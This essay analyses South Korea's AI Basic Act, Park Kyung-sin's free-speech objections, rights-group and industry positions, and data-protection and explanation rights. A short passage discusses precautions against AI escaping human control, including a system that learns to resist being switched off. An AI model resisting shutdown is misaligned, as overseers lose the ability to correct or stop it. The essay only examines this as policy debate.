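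Open Net's response to two earlier bills on false information and manipulated video shows its likely objections. Open Net (2023) argued that almost all video involves some editing, that public figures could use such rules against critical reporting and satire, and that it is censorship for an agency to decide what is false before a court does. Those bills restricted content, so the arguments apply only partly to a labelling rule. They apply more directly to the temporary measures, which would put pressure on platforms before any court had ruled.

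### Laws that ban deepfakes

Two other Korean laws ban some deepfakes outright. Park criticises both for not requiring that the material be false and for having no exception for parody.

The sex crimes law punishes anyone who edits or fabricates a person's image or voice, against that person's will, in a form that may cause sexual desire or shame. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won. Since October 2024, possessing or viewing such material has carried a sentence of up to three years in prison. Park observes that a truthful picture could fall under the law if someone had changed only the colour of the sky, and so could a nude satire of an official that is obviously unreal. He also argues that possession harms nobody until someone shares the image.

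In his Nashville talk, however, he said that the law "rightly bans" non-consensual deepfakes, according to Open Net. Falsity seems the wrong test for these, because a sexual image made against someone's will can humiliate them even if every viewer knows it is fake. Neither a label nor an obvious sign of editing removes that harm. Park's case for protecting political satire is better, particularly when nobody could mistake the image for a real event. His objection to punishing possession is also somewhat persuasive, although the state could reply that demand for such images encourages people to make more.

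The election law is closer to Article 31 because it uses both a label and a ban. From 90 days before an election, it bans making or distributing AI-generated sound, images or video for campaigning if they are hard to distinguish from reality. Before that period, the same material is lawful with a label. The rule applies even if the person shown has consented and the content misleads no one. Park says it could criminalize using AI to polish a candidate's profile photo, though a court might not regard a retouched photograph as the "virtual" image that the law describes. Because the rule covers only realistic material, it leaves room for crude or cartoonish parody but does not protect realistic parody. Park points out that AI lets small movements produce striking visuals that once required a large company's budget.

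Open Net said in October 2025 that it had filed a constitutional challenge to the election rule, and there is no sign of a ruling yet. The law's labelling rule may be the best argument against its ban, since a label restricts speech less and the Assembly considered it sufficient until 90 days before the vote. The government can answer that labels are easy to remove and that a fake released just before an election may do damage before anyone can correct it. That might justify a ban for the last few days, but it is a weak reason for a three-month ban.

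## Park, other rights groups and industry

Unlike Park, the Korean rights groups that campaigned over the AI Basic Act say it restrains AI too little. Technology companies complain that its duties are vague and costly to meet.

### The rights groups' case

Four groups campaigned together for a stricter law. Jinbonet, which has worked on technology and privacy since 1998, helped set up the Institute for Digital Rights, a research body. The other two are People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (PSPD), a civic watchdog, and Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers. *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report for Jinbonet and the Institute, objects that the Act bans no AI practices. The EU bans several, including social scoring, in which authorities rate people by their behaviour. The Korean government replied that only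 the EU had such bans and that they could hold back the industry.

Chang and colleagues also find the high-impact list too narrow, since it is unclear whether it covers emotion recognition or AI that courts use in judgments. They consider the penalties inadequate and point out that the Act defines "affected persons" without giving them a remedy. They call the exemption for defence and national security "toxic". The National Intelligence Service requested this exemption, and the groups accuse the agency of a long history of human rights violations and political interference.

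Like the rights groups, Park worries about state power, but his concern is mostly with officials who supervise AI companies. The rights groups worry more about police, immigration officers and intelligence agents who use AI on the public. In his chapter for Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Park mentions the security exemption only as something the Act shares with EU law. Such a brief mention is surprising in a free speech critique, because people who think the state is watching them tend to speak less freely.

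The groups made much the same demands throughout the drafting. After their protests in 2023, the science ministry dropped the clause on allowing AI first and regulating it later. According to Chang and colleagues, the ministry then told companies in closed meetings that it had "minimally incorporated" the critics' views. On 1 July 2024 the coalition published an opinion on the new Assembly's bills, aimed mainly at one that every member of the ruling party had signed. The coalition asked for named prohibitions, a longer high-risk list, penalties, remedies for people affected and disclosure of training data, and questioned whether a ministry devoted to promoting industry should be in charge.

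On 31 October the four groups followed this with a clause-by-clause comparison of eleven bills, *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024). Only one bill had a clause on prohibited AI, and it left what to prohibit entirely to a decree. Only one gave users of high-risk AI the right to an explanation and the right to object. The groups argued that a ban would be harder to pass later, once companies had built the systems and had a reason to resist. On 3 December they submitted their own bill as a petition, but the Assembly passed the committee's merged version, which contained some of what they wanted, including the definition of affected persons and the weak duty to assess effects on basic rights.

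Open Net did not sign the October opinion. There is no sign that it or Park commented on the AI bills of 2023 and 2024, so the available record shows no change in Park's position between drafts.

### Industry's case

The Korea Internet Corporations Association, whose members include Naver, Kakao, Google Korea and Meta, attacked the Act within days of the vote. In a paper covered by Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*, it called the Act a promotion law that blocks industry. By February 2025 industry was asking the Assembly for a grace period of two to three years, according to Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. In April the association's chairman called for postponing the Act by three years, but admitted at the same press conference that he was not sure postponement alone was the best solution, according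 to Asia Business Daily's *K-Internet Chairman Calls for Postponement of AI Basic Act Regulations*.

Foreign companies focused on the details. CCIA (2025), an American technology trade association, complained that the Act and the draft decree used the term "AI business" too broadly and inconsistently. It asked the ministry to separate the duties of AI developers from those of businesses that build AI into their own services. BSA told the ministry in December 2025 that its earlier concerns remained unresolved and that companies needed more specific guidance.

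The rights groups had raised a similar problem in their October opinion. They asked whether a hospital that diagnoses patients with another company's AI is an AI business or a user. Companies want to know what they must do, while the rights groups want to ensure that somebody owes the patient a duty. The ministry's narrow reading of the Act makes companies' obligations clearer but does little for the patient.

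The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, makes the most detailed case for changing the rules. Its *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* praises the Act's national strategy and most of its support for industry. ITIF wants the Assembly to remove the compulsory labels and the compute threshold, and to replace the paperwork for high-impact AI with measurable results that each sector's ministry would set. Under its proposal, the government's AI safety institute would test systems after release. ITIF also asked for a grace period before fines, which the government has since introduced, but did not ask for the whole Act to be delayed.

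ITIF agrees with Park about several provisions, but its proposal for the Act's definitions conflicts with his main principle. It objects that the definition of an AI system could cover a statistical model in a spreadsheet, and it would limit the term to machine learning whose parameters the provider or user does not know. This change would reduce the number of companies with duties, but it would single out a particular kind of software even more plainly than the Act does now. The rights groups had also objected that the bills' definition of AI was too broad, since it could include old-fashioned translation programs. They proposed the OECD's definition, which the Act adopted for AI systems and which ITIF now finds too broad.

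### Promotion or regulation

Critics disagree about whether the Act mainly promotes AI or mainly regulates it. Chang and colleagues say that it focuses too much on industry, while the internet companies' association thinks the regulation defeats the aim of promoting AI. According to 전수봉 (2025), writing for the Center for Free Enterprise, a free-market think tank, businesses welcomed the legal certainty and the promise of support but feared that the vague high-impact category would apply widely. Park describes the government's strategy as development-oriented across the political spectrum and doubts the Act's regulatory strength.

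Whether the Act mainly promotes or regulates AI depends partly on what one measures. The duties are the newer part, because an older statute on digitalisation already let the government support AI, according to the October opinion. But public money is going overwhelmingly into promotion. ITIF puts the government's AI budget at 10.1 trillion won for 2026, up from 3.3 trillion in 2025, though much of that spending would probably have happened without the Act. Because fines are small, a grace period applies and very few systems count as high-impact, promotion clearly dominates for now. That makes the industry's warnings look exaggerated and the burden Park objects to easier to justify.

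In March 2026 environmental, women's and digital rights organisations formed a new coalition, AI Civil Action. Yeo-kyung Chang, who directs the Institute for Digital Rights, describes its aims in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*. Chang mainly objects that the science ministry and its agencies control AI policy and review assessments of AI's effect on basic rights without consulting the National Human Rights Commission. In their October 2024 opinion, Jinbonet, the Institute, PSPD and Minbyun had called for an independent regulator. Such a regulator would remove the ministry's conflict of interest but would not satisfy Park, who objects to administrative bodies restricting communication without court review.

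Members of the Assembly filed nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, some to tighten the Act and others to loosen it (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would add AI that assigns work or manages staff to the high-impact list. Another would establish that developers may train AI on non-personal data, which is close to what Park wants.

### Park's alternative

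Park accepts some public action on AI but argues that it should fit how current AI works, which is by learning from very large data sets. According to Open Net, he named three aims in Nashville: wider access to training data, better protection for the people whose data it contains, and the removal of bias, hate and falsehood.

Access to data matters because large companies can buy data that smaller ones cannot afford. Park wants governments to open more of their data, and he complains that Korean court decisions are still unavailable for machine learning because of data protection concerns. He also thinks copyright should not stop a machine from learning the ideas in a book, just as it does not stop a human reader. In his talk of 27 October 2025, he supported a right for people to move their data between services and rules requiring platforms to work with one another (Open Net). Both would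 weaken the biggest platforms' hold on data.

Park explains why data quality matters by comparing AI training to a child's education. Adults choose textbook content carefully, and he thinks civil society groups and developers should choose training data just as carefully. He argues that the government must have no say in the content, because it could remove whatever embarrasses it. He gives the example of Chinese AI that stalls when asked about Tiananmen Square.

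During the autumn of 2025, Park's focus moved from loosening existing data rules to considering a new one, though the two positions are compatible. On 26 September he spoke mainly about laws that keep data away from developers, according to Open Net (2025). A week later in Nashville he also discussed removing harmful material, but spoke only of bringing civil society and technical experts together to do it. On 27 October he suggested that "maybe" a regulation should force developers to clean their data but not specify what they must remove. He repeated the idea on 11 December and warned that governments could use "AI sovereignty", the push for national control over AI, as an excuse to censor training data (Open Net, 2025).

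The new rule is hard to reconcile with his own case against the Act. He suggests in his chapter that machine learning may be a communicative activity protected by the Constitution, and he compares a language model's training with an author's reading. Nobody makes an author remove false or hateful books from a library before reading there. A duty to clean training data would interfere with machine learning far more than a label on the output does. The government would also need a way to tell whether a developer had done enough. Officials would be judging content if they looked at what the developer had removed, and if they checked only that it had followed a process and kept records, the rule would be much like the plans and documents that Article 34 already requires for high-impact AI.

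One of Park's examples is also weaker than he suggests. He says Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, became racist and sexist because of the Twitter data it was trained on, but Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by users after the chatbot's launch in 2016. Careful selection of the original data would not have been enough to prevent that.

On 27 October Park also discussed a different kind of rule with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. According to Open Net, the two agreed on the importance of what Park calls "singularity control". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines escape human control. Park would restrict when an AI system may receive both a general command to preserve itself and an independent physical body with which to carry it out.

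This is a precaution against AI itself, though Park has written that AI brings no inherent danger. The two views are consistent if his denial applies only to today's systems. In a lecture at UC Davis in January 2026, he again called AI "currently" a tool that produces the most probable response, according to Open Net's *AI regulation we need* (2026). The lecture took its title from Isaac Asimov's three laws of robots, the last of which lets a robot protect itself only if this conflicts with neither human safety nor human orders. But a rule about bodies would not cover software that can do serious harm through a network, and a rule about commands would not cover a system that learned to resist being switched off without being told to.

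### The ban on re-identification

Park's most practical proposal concerns pseudonymisation, which means removing identifying details from personal data so that only someone with extra information can tell whose it is. Korean data protection law makes this a condition of using personal data for scientific research without consent. Asking every patient for permission to use old health records, for instance, would be expensive and often impossible. Article 28-5 of the same law then bans re-identification completely. Civil society groups had demanded the ban as a safeguard, but Park explains how it works against the people it was meant to protect:

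1. A hospital replaces the names in its patients' records with codes and supplies the coded records for research, which may include training an AI model.
2. A patient asks whether the research uses their record, or asks the hospital to withdraw it.
3. To find the record, the hospital has to connect the patient's name with a code.
4. Making that connection is re-identification, so the hospital replies that the law forbids it to help.

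Park thinks a Supreme Court judgment of July 2025 made matters worse. The court held that pseudonymisation is not "processing" of personal data, so people cannot stop it by using their right to halt processing. Park says civil society groups now want a moratorium on all pseudonymisation, because people lose control of their data once it is pseudonymised. This would leave developers with less data, so a ban meant to protect privacy would harm both sides.

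In about 2023, Open Net unsuccessfully proposed a bill to create an exception modelled on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Park would let data holders re-identify a record when the person it describes wants to inspect it or stop its use, but would keep re-identification for other purposes restricted. He would also treat pseudonymisation as processing, so that people could object to it, but would not require their prior consent.

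This is a sensible repair, but changing Article 28-5 would not be enough. Article 28-7 separately exempts data pseudonymised for research, statistics or archiving from the rights to inspect data and halt its processing. Open Net itself had campaigned to limit the exemption to those purposes, and the Assembly agreed. A patient whose record went into medical research would therefore still be unable to exercise these rights unless the Assembly narrowed that exemption too. Withdrawal also comes too late if a model has already learned from the record. Park writes that machine learning does not retain the personal data, but researchers have recovered passages of training text from language models, so a trained model may still contain it.

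A dispute over airport surveillance shows how much the right to inspect data can matter. Chang recounts it in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)*. The justice ministry let contractors train AI on about 170 million immigration records, including facial images, for a system meant to spot suspicious behaviour. Campaigners stopped the project, but the state refused to tell complainants whether it had used their data, so they struggled to show that they were victims. The Constitutional Court dismissed their case in 2026 because the project had already ended.

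Chang and Park would probably agree that people should be able to find out how others use their data. They disagree more about consent. Chang opposes plans to let developers use personal data without consent if the data protection commission approves, and says this could dismantle a core principle of privacy law. Park is more willing to give up prior consent in return for a right to object.

### People judged by AI

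Better data cannot replace duties on those who use AI to make decisions. Chang and colleagues describe a woman in Serbia who lost her welfare benefits because an automated system counted donations for her daughter's funeral, about 170 euros, as regular income. More diverse training data might reduce such mistakes, but to get her benefits back she needed an explanation and an official who could reverse the decision. Similarly, improving the Amazon hiring tool that Park cites, which he thinks learned from too few successful women, would help future applicants but not those it had already rejected.

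Park answered in Nashville that existing rules already cover high-risk fields. Korean law partly supports him. Article 37-2 of the data protection law lets people refuse a fully automated decision, or demand an explanation of it, if it significantly affects their rights or duties. That can protect someone whose loan application a computer rejects, whether or not the AI Basic Act applies.

The protection is much weaker when a person takes part in the decision. Chang says that recruitment software may give an applicant a "level 2 rating" that neither the applicant nor the employer understands. If a manager then relies on the rating to reject the applicant, the decision is no longer fully automated. The science ministry's guideline also mostly leaves such systems out of the high-impact category, so both laws have the same gap. Employment and discrimination laws still apply, but an applicant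 who can't find out how the software produced the rating will struggle to prove a violation.

The AI Basic Act does not close this gap. Article 3 states the principle that people significantly affected by AI should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation, as far as is technically and reasonably possible. But Chang points out that the Act does not specify how they can get one or challenge the result. ITIF lists Article 34 among the provisions that protect affected people, but that article requires a plan for protecting users, and the ministry considers the employer to be the user of hiring software. People affected by AI can complain to the ministry, which may order a business to correct a breach, but the Act gives them no right to a new decision.

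Park also believes there is a fundamental limit to how far anyone can explain an AI system. In their October opinion, the rights groups ask, in effect, who will be accountable if a business uses AI it cannot explain for an important decision. The rights groups have the stronger argument. A bank may be able to tell an applicant that their income was too low without explaining every calculation inside a model. If it cannot give even a basic reason like that, it should not leave the decision to the model.

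A related problem is that Article 37-2 does not cover the fully automated decisions that administrative law allows public bodies to make. The usual justification is that people can already challenge official decisions under general administrative law. But participants at a seminar of administrative lawyers on 1 September 2026 called for public AI to be explainable and open to objection, according to 박종진 (2026) in *공공·행정 AI 활용, 설명성 갖추고 이의제기 가능해야*.

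The next day Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party and eleven other lawmakers filed a bill that would create such rights. 김미정 (2026), in *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의…공공서비스·국민 권리 강화*, reports that the bill would let people demand an explanation of an AI judgment, object to it, have it reviewed and seek redress for harm. A new subcommittee would investigate violations and order corrections. The bill would be a special law on public services and citizens' rights, alongside the AI Basic Act, though it also lists finance and labour among its fields. Its value to job and loan applicants would depend on whether it applied to private companies and whether an "AI judgment" included a score that a human then followed.

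Park's principle would favour a right to reasons and review for anyone refused a job or a loan, whether a person or a program made the decision. That would avoid burdening AI as such and would also help people harmed by careless human decisions. There is still a case for stricter rules for software, because a biased tool can reject the same people at every company that buys it, while a biased manager can reject them at only one. Park argues that automation amplifies the risks of whatever people automate, so his theory allows for that extra protection.
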